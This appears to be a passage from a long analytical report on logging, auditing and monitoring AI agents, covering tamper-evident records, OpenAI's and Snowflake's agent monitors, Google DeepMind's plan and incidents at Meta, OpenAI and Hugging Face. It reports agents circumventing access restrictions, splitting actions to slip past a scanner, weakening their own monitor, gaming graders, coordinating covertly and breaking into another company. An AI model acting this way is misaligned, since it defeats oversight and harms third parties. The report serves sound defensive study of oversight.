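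The researchers also give formulas for measuring the conditions. "Action coverage" is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and "record fidelity" is the average share of the necessary fields that the log retains for those actions. If a log contains all 40 of a run's tool calls but only two of the five necessary fields for each, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 40%. A run counts as auditable if its scores reach thresholds that the operator sets, but the researchers offer no guidance on how high to set them.

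Their evidence that current systems fall short is mostly indirect. An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such flaws make a log less trustworthy, but the scan did not measure whether anyone could audit a run. The tool can also raise many false alarms. An automatic review of 680 findings from a later version, run on another agent platform, classed 615 as likely false positives. Their survey of published work provides more direct evidence, as it found only two approaches that protect records against undetected changes.

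Nian and colleagues also report tests of Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that some of them developed. It extracts the text from each call, scans it for signs of risk, and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also produces signed, hash-chained records of its decisions.

Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and more than 23.1 milliseconds to 1% of them. At the median, a 40-step run would take a third of a second longer, which is about 0.2% of the 150 seconds in the Safety Sentry example. The researchers' breakdown of the 8.3 milliseconds includes the network request, the scan and the rule check, but not writing the record. The figure is therefore good evidence that a simple blocking check can be fast, but weaker evidence of how much logging slows the agent.

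Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 40 calls per run would trigger about one false alarm every two runs.

Reconstructing events without a proper log is much harder. The researchers tested a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can later infer which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests, but only 21% to 25% in a harder test that removed all agent identifiers. The method can't recover a missing approval or repair an altered record. All three sets of evidence come from the researchers' own tools, and they have not fully audited any deployed system.

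### When the agent's memory changes

A list of tool calls may record what an agent did but not why. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent early in a long conversation, "Don't refund my old card, I've lost it." To save space, the software later replaces the early messages with a summary that omits this request, and the agent refunds the old card. The log shows a valid call, an allowed amount and a successful payment, but not that the summary left out the customer's instruction.

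This kind of compression is called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction software kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. They propose a hash-chained record whenever information moves between the model's input, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such transfers, and timed 2,500 of each:

| Transfer | What happens | Median | 99th percentile | Mean record size |
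|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or web page reaches the model | 16.0 µs | 58.8 µs | 421 bytes |
| Context assembly | Software loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | 12.5 µs | 23.9 µs | 499 bytes |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | 81.6 µs | 150.2 µs | 530 bytes |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later runs | 15.2 µs | 39.0 µs | 504 bytes |
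| Consolidation | Software merges saved memories | 15.3 µs | 75.1 µs | 520 bytes |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | 22.1 µs | 58.9 µs | 711 bytes |
| Rollback | Software restores an earlier state | 14.9 µs | 52.5 µs | 479 bytes |
| Delegation | The agent gives a task to another agent | 15.3 µs | 23.3 µs | 530 bytes |

A microsecond (µs) is a thousandth of a millisecond. Compaction takes longest because the software compares identifiers, such as order numbers, before and after compaction. The record also lists which of the user's constraints survived and points to the full transcript. In the example, an auditor could trace the refund back to the compaction and find the missing instruction.

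String comparison can't detect whether a summary preserves a constraint in different words. Checking this takes another model call, which the times in the table don't include. The call could take seconds at the speeds of the judges described earlier, but it is needed only when compaction occurs.

Consolidation can remove the source of a claim, so that the claim reads as fact. Suppose an agent saves a customer's message as "customer says the manager approved refunds up to £500". If the software later shortens this to "refunds up to £500 approved", the agent may act on it in its next run. A record of the source would let an auditor trace the claim back to the customer. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this loss of source information occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

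The researchers tested their records on 120 normal runs and 120 with deliberate faults:

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Transfer records, without model checks | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Full transfer records | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The test favours the new records because the researchers chose faults that occur at the transfers these records log, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval. Real failures will include some that nobody anticipated. The test still shows that a log of tool calls alone can miss most faults of this kind. When the researchers removed the links between inputs and outputs from the full records, they could trace only 58 of the 120 faulty runs.

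A run with 1,000 transfers needs about half a megabyte of storage at roughly 500 bytes per record, excluding the original texts and images. For agents that operate a computer through screenshots, Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for the same number of transfers.

### What an audit write costs

Published times for writing one hash-chained record differ by a factor of more than 10,000:

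| Source | Setting | Time per record |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Tool control inside an operating system's kernel | 0.73 µs |
| Shah and Kathrotia | Python test software | 12.5 to 81.6 µs |
| Xi | Test program, in memory | 39 to 56 µs |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Python prototype | 48 µs |
| Xi | Pilot product, with a database | 6,340 to 8,870 µs |

The lowest figure, from *Governed MCP* (2026), is too small to include waiting for a disk. Shah and Kathrotia don't report waiting for one either. Their times cover building and hashing a record, which is only part of saving it.

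Xi measured audit-log writes in a design that separates an agent's personality, which its owner can edit freely, from the work that the organisation audits. A simplified test program kept the log in memory, while a pilot product for financial institutions used a database. The database writes took a median of 6.34 milliseconds in one mode and 8.87 in another, between 110 and 230 times as long as the writes in memory.

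An in-memory test gives a lower bound on logging delay because the software doesn't have to send the record to another program, wait for the database to commit it, or compete with other users for access. The record also disappears if the machine loses power. An operator who wants a log that survives a crash should plan for a delay of milliseconds.

Medians also don't show occasional slow writes. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder closes a batch and signs a blockchain transaction at every hundredth event, which takes about 30 milliseconds. This raises the average from 0.05 to roughly 0.35 milliseconds per event. The recorder could close batches in the background, as long as it has already saved the individual records.

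### The interval before a record is safe

A record waiting in memory can be lost in a crash, and anyone who takes over the machine before the record reaches safe storage can alter or delete it. A hash chain may reveal the tampering, but it can't restore the record.

*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022), a paper on operating-system security, explains that existing audit systems often left records unprotected for tens of seconds, while an attacker may need just a few hundred milliseconds to tamper with them. Tamper-evident systems could also raise false alarms, because a log failed verification if the machine crashed before saving its latest hashes.

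Saving every record immediately would close the interval, but an operating system can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second. Ahmad and colleagues needed 19.4 microseconds to send one 512-byte block to a fast drive. At 200,000 records a second, sending each record as its own block would take almost four seconds for every second of work. Sending 2,000 blocks together raised throughput 78-fold, which is why audit systems save records in batches.

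HardLog treats two kinds of event differently:

- Before a program starts another program or changes its permissions, HardLog sends all waiting records to a separate storage device and makes the program wait until they are safe. Attackers usually need such an event to take control.
- After more frequent events, such as reading a file, the program continues at once. The records reach the device within 15 milliseconds.

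The device accepts new records but doesn't let the monitored machine change or delete old ones. The system slowed a range of ordinary programs by an average of 6.3%.

The same division suits agents, with payments, deletions, shell commands and changes to the agent's own permissions as the critical events. Saving all waiting records before each of these is especially useful because a malicious web page can take over an agent as soon as the model reads it, and the agent may then run a command that erases the log. If the software has to save the record of the page before the command runs, investigators will still have evidence of the cause.

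HardLog is a research prototype that requires extra hardware. Its repository, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado's *Hardlog* (2022), has been read-only since August 2025. A company whose agents run in a cloud can't plug in such a device, but it can send records to a log server that the agents have no permission to change. Three of HardLog's researchers also worked on Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues' *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (2023), a paper on how to store a wider range of events immediately.

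### Can the agent afford to wait for its log?

Agents produce far fewer events than operating systems, so the main objection to immediate writes mostly doesn't apply to them. By Xi's figures, waiting for a database to save each intended tool call before making it would add 0.25 to 0.35 seconds to the 40-step, 150-second run, or about 0.2%. Waiting for each result to be saved as well would double the delay. Even a distant log server that took 100 milliseconds per write would add only 4 seconds, or 2.7%, if the agent waited once per step.

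Xi's product measurements support the same conclusion. All the controls around the agent's work, including checks for confidential data, took a median of 69.4 milliseconds per run in one mode and 41 in the other. In both modes, this was about 0.1% of total time, excluding the wait for human approval.

The evidence is limited, however. The two database figures come from 20 and 11 writes in a single pilot product. Even if all 31 were quick, as many as one in ten writes overall could be slow. None of these studies measured the delay when many agents write to one busy log.

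A chain shared by all agents could become a bottleneck, because the software needs the previous record's hash to finish each new record. At 8.87 milliseconds per write, one chain can take about 113 records a second, but a thousand agents that each write a record every 3.75 seconds would produce about 267 a second. If each run has its own chain, runs don't have to wait for each other, and the operator can still combine the latest hashes from all runs every minute and store the result elsewhere.

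These figures justify making an agent wait until its intention record is saved before it makes a payment, deletes something or runs a shell command. For a lookup that changes nothing, the software can usually save the record after a short delay with a fixed limit, as long as it does so before the next critical action. If the shop's log server fails, the agent can keep looking up orders for a while, but it should hold refunds until the log is back.

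## OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents: review after the work is done

Logs offer no protection until someone reads them, and a large company's agents produce far more than its employees could read. OpenAI uses a language model to do most of the reading for the coding agents its own staff use. This monitor, which OpenAI described in March 2026, runs in the background and reads a session after the agent has finished.

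### What the monitor reads and what it found

In March, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. The monitor receives everything the agent saw, every tool call it made, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The reasoning helps because the same action can be innocent or not. For example, the tool call that deletes a failing test looks the same whether the employee asked for the deletion or the agent did it to hide the failure.

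The monitor looks for behaviour that departs from what the user intended and grades suspicious sessions by severity. OpenAI sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes of the session's end.

Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert at the highest severity level. If the total was 30 million, about one trajectory in 30,000 triggered a moderate alert. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read closely. In some of the real cases, agents had worked around restrictions or tried to send files outside the company. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage, or any motive beyond finishing the task.

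OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. For 30 million sessions, the uncovered 0.1% would be 30,000 sessions, which would contain about one moderate case if they resembled the monitored ones. They may not, because a set-up that bypasses the standard monitoring may also bypass the standard restrictions.

Coverage also depends on which traffic a company counts. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR found 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the company's stronger models through its general programming interface, the estimate was only 75% to 94%. The reviewers also found ways agents could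 have kept actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

### Why employees' reports don't measure recall

OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, as well as cases they had not reported. This comparison measures the monitor's recall only on problems that employees happened to notice. An employee will probably notice that an agent has deleted her folder, but she is less likely to notice that it read a password it didn't need.

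Suppose agents misbehave in 400 sessions. The monitor flags the 200 in which the damage is conspicuous and misses the 200 in which the agent leaves few traces. If employees report ten of the conspicuous cases, the monitor will have caught all ten, though its recall is 50%. More reports wouldn't reveal the problem as long as employees miss the same cases as the monitor.

Even a fair sample would have to be large to show that recall is high. A monitor with recall *r* catches all of *n* independent cases with probability *r*ⁿ. At a recall of 74%, it would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on ten reports is weak evidence that recall is higher than 74%. With 50 reports, a monitor would need a recall of about 94% to have the same 5% chance of a perfect score.

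One reader objected publicly that employees' reports were a low standard and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. A researcher who works on the system replied that an agent would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor should be able to detect the planning because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. The researcher added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks had become a high priority.

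This was a reasonable reply in March, but it holds only while models' reasoning remains readable. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its figures from internal use depend on what the monitors can detect.

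Readers also worried that a model that was hiding something might not report another copy of itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for such collusion and measure it, but thought the most powerful models were the best choice of monitor for now. Most of the misbehaviour came from agents trying too hard to complete a task, or to appear to complete it. OpenAI also checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

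The extra monitors help more if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful sessions, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same sessions. Models from one company probably fall somewhere in between, because they share much of their training and so can have the same blind spot without any collusion.

### When a run lasts for days

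Reviewing sessions after they end works better for short tasks than for long ones. If a task takes ten minutes, a serious case reaches a reviewer at most 40 minutes after the harmful action. If an agent works for three days and does something harmful in the first hour, the case may not reach a reviewer for almost three days.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that can work for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access,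 then published its work there.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Several later record-breaking entries used it and credited the model's submission. The damage was slight, but OpenAI could not have taken back a trade secret either.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model, which then got around it through steps that could each look acceptable. A check that examines one action at a time can miss this. Similarly, if refunds above £100 need approval, the shop's refund agent could issue three £90 refunds to the same customer. Each would pass, and only a check that examines all three together would detect that £270 had gone out without approval.

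OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

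The pause can prevent the hundreds of steps that might follow, but it can stop the step that triggered it only if that step was waiting for the verdict. The user who makes the decision knows what she asked for, so she can quickly recognise a false alarm. But she also wants the work finished, and may not know enough about security to see why a strange command is dangerous.

#### The replay test

To test the new monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it reran or what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught.

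A small test would provide little evidence about recall even if the monitor had caught everything. The model doesn't behave identically each time, and OpenAI could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. If the model repeats its misbehaviour in ten of 20 reruns, only those ten test the monitor, and catching all ten would again be weak evidence of recall above 74%. OpenAI had also used the observed failures to develop the safeguards, so the test doesn't show how well they would work on a new kind of failure.

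A "low severity" rating can also depend on luck. One missed command would have stopped every process that the model had permission to stop on a shared computing system, but it timed out before it ran. In another missed case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' parts of the system, but failed. An operator who grades cases by their outcome would call both minor, but might not if she graded them by what could have happened.

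OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It doesn't say how often these occur, but even a low rate would matter over a long run. With a check every 30 minutes and a false alarm on 1% of checks, 38% of day-long runs would be stopped unnecessarily at least once. A user at her desk may lose ten minutes, but if the session pauses at midnight and she returns at eight, she loses eight hours of the agent's working time.

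### Shorter gaps between checks

By October, OpenAI had expanded the monitoring again. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers, from probes on the model's internal activity to automated investigations, with people responding to the alerts. For internal Codex traffic, a reviewer model now checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is also moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

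A case from September shows roughly how long detection now takes. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run was still under way, so the team could investigate before it ended. At 3.75 seconds per step, though, an agent can take 288 steps in 18 minutes.

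The October system also looks for missed cases. For some kinds of traffic, probes screen everything first, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer. If that layer found three harmful sessions in the sample, the unflagged traffic would contain about 3/0.05 = 60. If the probes had correctly flagged another 140, their recall would be about 140 out of 200, or 70%.

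This method is better than counting employees' reports because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But it counts only the missed cases that the next layer can detect. It also doesn't provide an estimate for the coding agents, because their traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer model.

A monitor must also keep working when agents have access to its code or settings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in early October two of OpenAI's agents weakened parts of the monitoring during internal coding tasks, apparently because they read ordinary instructions as permission. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) adds that nothing stopped either run automatically. As with their own logs, agents should therefore have no permission to change their own monitor.

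More independent evidence may follow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will work inside OpenAI to assess the monitoring of the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

OpenAI has not published its monitor's precision, but a company that sells cloud data services has released figures for a similar detector. Snowflake tested it on records of its own agents, looking mainly for people who direct an agent towards hacking or other unauthorised activity. These are the vendor's own figures for 610 flagged sessions that it reviewed:

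| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Of the 610 sessions the monitor flagged, 21 were confirmed harmful, a precision of 3.4%. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were harmful, precision would rise only to 8%. Most flags came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing the company's own defences.

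If Snowflake had blocked every flagged session, it would have stopped 561 pieces of authorised work to stop 21 confirmed cases, or about 27 for each confirmed case. If each false stop wasted ten minutes of an engineer's time, at $90 an hour, the 561 false stops would cost about $8,400, or $400 per confirmed case. Blocking would then be worthwhile if the average confirmed case did more than $400 of damage that later review couldn't undo.

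That is a small burden for preventing a leak of customer data, but the comparison overstates the benefit of blocking. Some of the confirmed cases were attempts that something else had already blocked, so stopping them would have prevented no harm. The false stops would also fall mostly on the same few people, such as security engineers, who will soon look for a tool without the detector if their agents stop several times a day.

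Snowflake warns that these figures don't represent accuracy in production. It reviewed only sessions the detector had flagged, so they don't measure how many harmful sessions the detector missed. Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy with faster models in its plans for the next phase. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even for a useless detector. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

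A later version of Snowflake's page omits the 610 sessions and the results of their review. It describes a two-stage detector, similar in structure to Anthropic's classifiers, and reports two new trials. The first covered about 6,000 sessions from employees whose job was to test the company's systems by attacking them. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts after accounting for what each was allowed to do. The trial shows that information about permissions can remove false alarms, but not whether the detector would catch an employee who misused those permissions.

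In the second trial, the detector scanned about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff and flagged three people. Snowflake confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two had been doing normal development work. One in three is much higher than 3.4%, but the new figure is per person instead of per session, and three cases are consistent with a true precision from about 1% to 91%.

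Snowflake also used three other models to review every trajectory, including those the detector had passed, and sent disagreements to people. This could have produced an estimate of recall, but Snowflake doesn't give one.

### The people who read the alerts

Snowflake's detector now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewers would need up to nine hours a day. At the old precision of 3.4%, they would find about one real case among the 36.

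It is hard to stay alert in such a job. A reviewer who dismissed all 610 of Snowflake's original flags without reading them would have been right at least 92% of the time. Computer security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Tired reviewers reduce the recall of the whole system, as a weak second stage does in a two-stage classifier.

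Keeping staff ready to read alerts promptly can cost more than the reading itself. Seven alerts a day at 15 minutes each take less than two hours. But having one person ready at any hour means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least four full-time employees, plus cover for holidays and illness. A company could instead have people on call at home, or let night alerts wait until morning.

Reviewers also need to understand the work they are checking. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. When the monitor flags a decision, someone has to judge whether it was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill in sorting alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents closely and spend less on monitoring the others. An agent that summarises meetings needs less scrutiny than one that checks loan applications.

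Some critics would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restrictions matter, but reply that they only prevent failures a company has predicted. The two approaches also support each other. If an agent can't send money or delete data, fewer of its mistakes are urgent, and reviewers can take longer over each alert.

### Google DeepMind's plan

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), a plan Google DeepMind published in June 2026, proposes treating the company's internal agents as possible insider threats and timing each check according to the harm an action could do. For low-risk actions that Google can reverse, a monitor may read the transcript later. For particularly dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, the check must finish before the agent acts.

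Google DeepMind's plan sets four levels of detection according to how well a model can evade monitoring, and three levels of response according to how much harm it could do. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* lists the kinds of response as delayed alerts, limits on access and the ability to shut an agent down. Google DeepMind expects to rely less on the chain of thought and more on what agents do, and possibly on their internal activity, as models get better at concealing their reasoning.

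Shah and Flynn list three measures of a monitoring system: coverage, recall and time to response. If recall refers only to monitored traffic, the share of harmful actions that the company stops in time is

coverage × recall × share of detected cases with a response in time.

High coverage means little without high recall and timely responses. With 99.9% coverage, 80% recall and a timely response in half of the detected cases, the company stops about 40% of harmful actions before they cause damage. Increasing coverage to 100% would add almost nothing, while responding in time to 90% of detected cases would raise the share stopped to 72%.

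Google DeepMind has also built a prototype that reviews coding agents' work in the background, and used it to analyse a million tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, which matches OpenAI's experience. Shah and Flynn don't say how many events the prototype flagged or missed. The analysis helped the company build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, which responds to problems such as accidental data deletion as they emerge.

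### Two hours at Meta

A case at Meta in March 2026 shows that it can be hard to decide which actions are low-risk. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen an incident report. The colleague followed the advice, and some employees gained access to company and user data they had no permission to see.

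The exposure lasted about two hours. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and a source told reporters there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The agent was only part of the cause, and Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that Meta's internal report mentions further, unspecified issues.

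According to the fuller account, the agent only posted a message, and a colleague then made the change that exposed the data, though Srikumar and Nguyen write that the agent exposed it. A rule that blocks dangerous commands would have blocked nothing, because the agent ran none. A monitor that read the agent's trajectory could have flagged the unapproved post, but the colleague's change would not appear in that trajectory.

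Suppose a monitor like OpenAI's March system had sent the post to a reviewer 30 minutes after it appeared, and the reviewer had needed ten more minutes to warn the colleague. If the colleague had followed the advice immediately, the data would have been open for 40 minutes, plus the time to reverse the change. A hook that held the post until the engineer approved it would have given her a chance to catch the bad advice before her colleague saw it. She might have approved it anyway, since it looked plausible enough for her colleague to follow.

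## The Hugging Face incident: what alerts and logs did and did not do

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents did not cover the agents OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. In July 2026, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were responsible, although its monitoring systems had raised two alerts about them before the attack began.

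### A test with reduced safeguards

The incident happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation using ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that ran with reduced safeguards for the test.

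METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found each other on an improvised message board. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the software they thought would grade them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grading worked. They obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

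### Nine days

| Date | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and exchange messages | A team inside OpenAI notices |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage that the agents caused | OpenAI takes the affected server offline and fixes the flaw |
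| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations | The leaders in charge of incident response don't realise what the message board means |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and shuts the agents out, but doesn't know whose they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI, a customer, asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert concerns other activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs but sees no link to Hugging Face |
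| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compare evidence and make the link |

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI detected the attack about nine days later. The delay was 11 days if counted from 9 July, when the agents first ran code on a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The alert of 19 July came eight days and seven hours after the leak, but it concerned something else, and the attack had already been over for six days.

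Hugging Face was much faster. The last action it could recover took place at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak. Detection was only part of the reason the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers could not determine why.

Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild its servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. The delay also harmed OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in a later run used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an internal server, then took over other parts of OpenAI's research systems.

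For roughly the first two and a half of the nine days, the agents were attacking and no monitor alerted OpenAI. For almost three more days, Hugging Face knew of the attack but had not announced it. For about the last four, OpenAI knew about the break-in but not that its agents were behind it. Staff had received the ignored alert two weeks before the attack.

### No monitor on research runs

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work and monitored research runs less closely. It had a reason to turn off the classifiers for ExploitGym, because blocking hacking attempts would spoil a test of hacking. But a background monitor would have suited the evaluation, since it can read everything without changing what the agent does, and leaving it out did not make the results more accurate.

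The agents' reasoning contained plenty of evidence for such a monitor to use. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF infra" means Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and usually carried on anyway.

None of the agents warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting tool would give agents a way to warn someone, but an operator can't count on them to use it.

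### The alert of 27 June

The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. A sweep is unremarkable in a hacking test, but OpenAI's responders also knew that the agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, date the company's knowledge to late May, when its internal team saw agents on the open internet. The technical report doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue. Mowshowitz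 (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning and no word-for-word reasoning from the models. An audit of an incident like this needs a record of people's decisions and reasons as much as of the agents' actions.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did act on the 5 July alert and had a rebuilt server running early the next day, but the agents had a new message board on that server within 63 hours.

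The repair had closed one flaw but had not changed what made the agents look for flaws. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to ask what the agents were trying to achieve and delay the restart until there was an answer.

### Evidence in two places

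Hugging Face had records of what the attackers did on its servers, but nothing that identified them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model was behind the attack. The agents' transcripts were held by OpenAI, which had no reason to search them for a break-in at another company.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' account on the outside service.

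OpenAI could probably have made the link sooner. When it later collected transcripts for METR and Redwood, its search terms included Hugging Face's web address. The same search on 16 July would have found the relevant runs, though perhaps among many harmless mentions. Hugging Face could have made the match easier by publishing the server and account names in its disclosure. Victims are often reluctant to publish such details because doing so shows the attacker how much they know, but they can send them privately to the companies whose systems appear in their logs.

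### Replaying the attack against newer safeguards

OpenAI has since tested its safeguards on records of the incident. One is auto-review, a blocking check for Codex. Before the software runs a tool call that needs special permission, a second model reads the call and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on some of the runs, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

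The claim about the monitor is plausible because so many agents took part. Suppose 50 agents each do something that a weak monitor flags 10% of the time. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one agent is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

The more agents that attempt a step, the more likely it is that at least one gets past a blocking check. If the check stops 90% of attempts and 50 agents try the same step, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.5%. That agent can then post what it learned for the others to use.

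Replays are still much weaker evidence than live detection. OpenAI chose runs it already knew to be harmful, so the experiments don't measure false alarms, and a check that flagged every tool call would have scored even higher. OpenAI gives neither the number of runs it tested nor a false-alarm rate. It adds that the classifiers in its products would have flagged the hacking answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. But hacking was the assigned task, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged agents that stayed within the rules.

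False alarms would have mattered here, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have 200 false alerts to investigate. At half an hour each, that is 100 hours of work, and the alert for the real attack could be anywhere among them.

OpenAI says that its reviews of old runs now catch more of this kind of behaviour, but as in its earlier replay test, the company knew what it was looking for.

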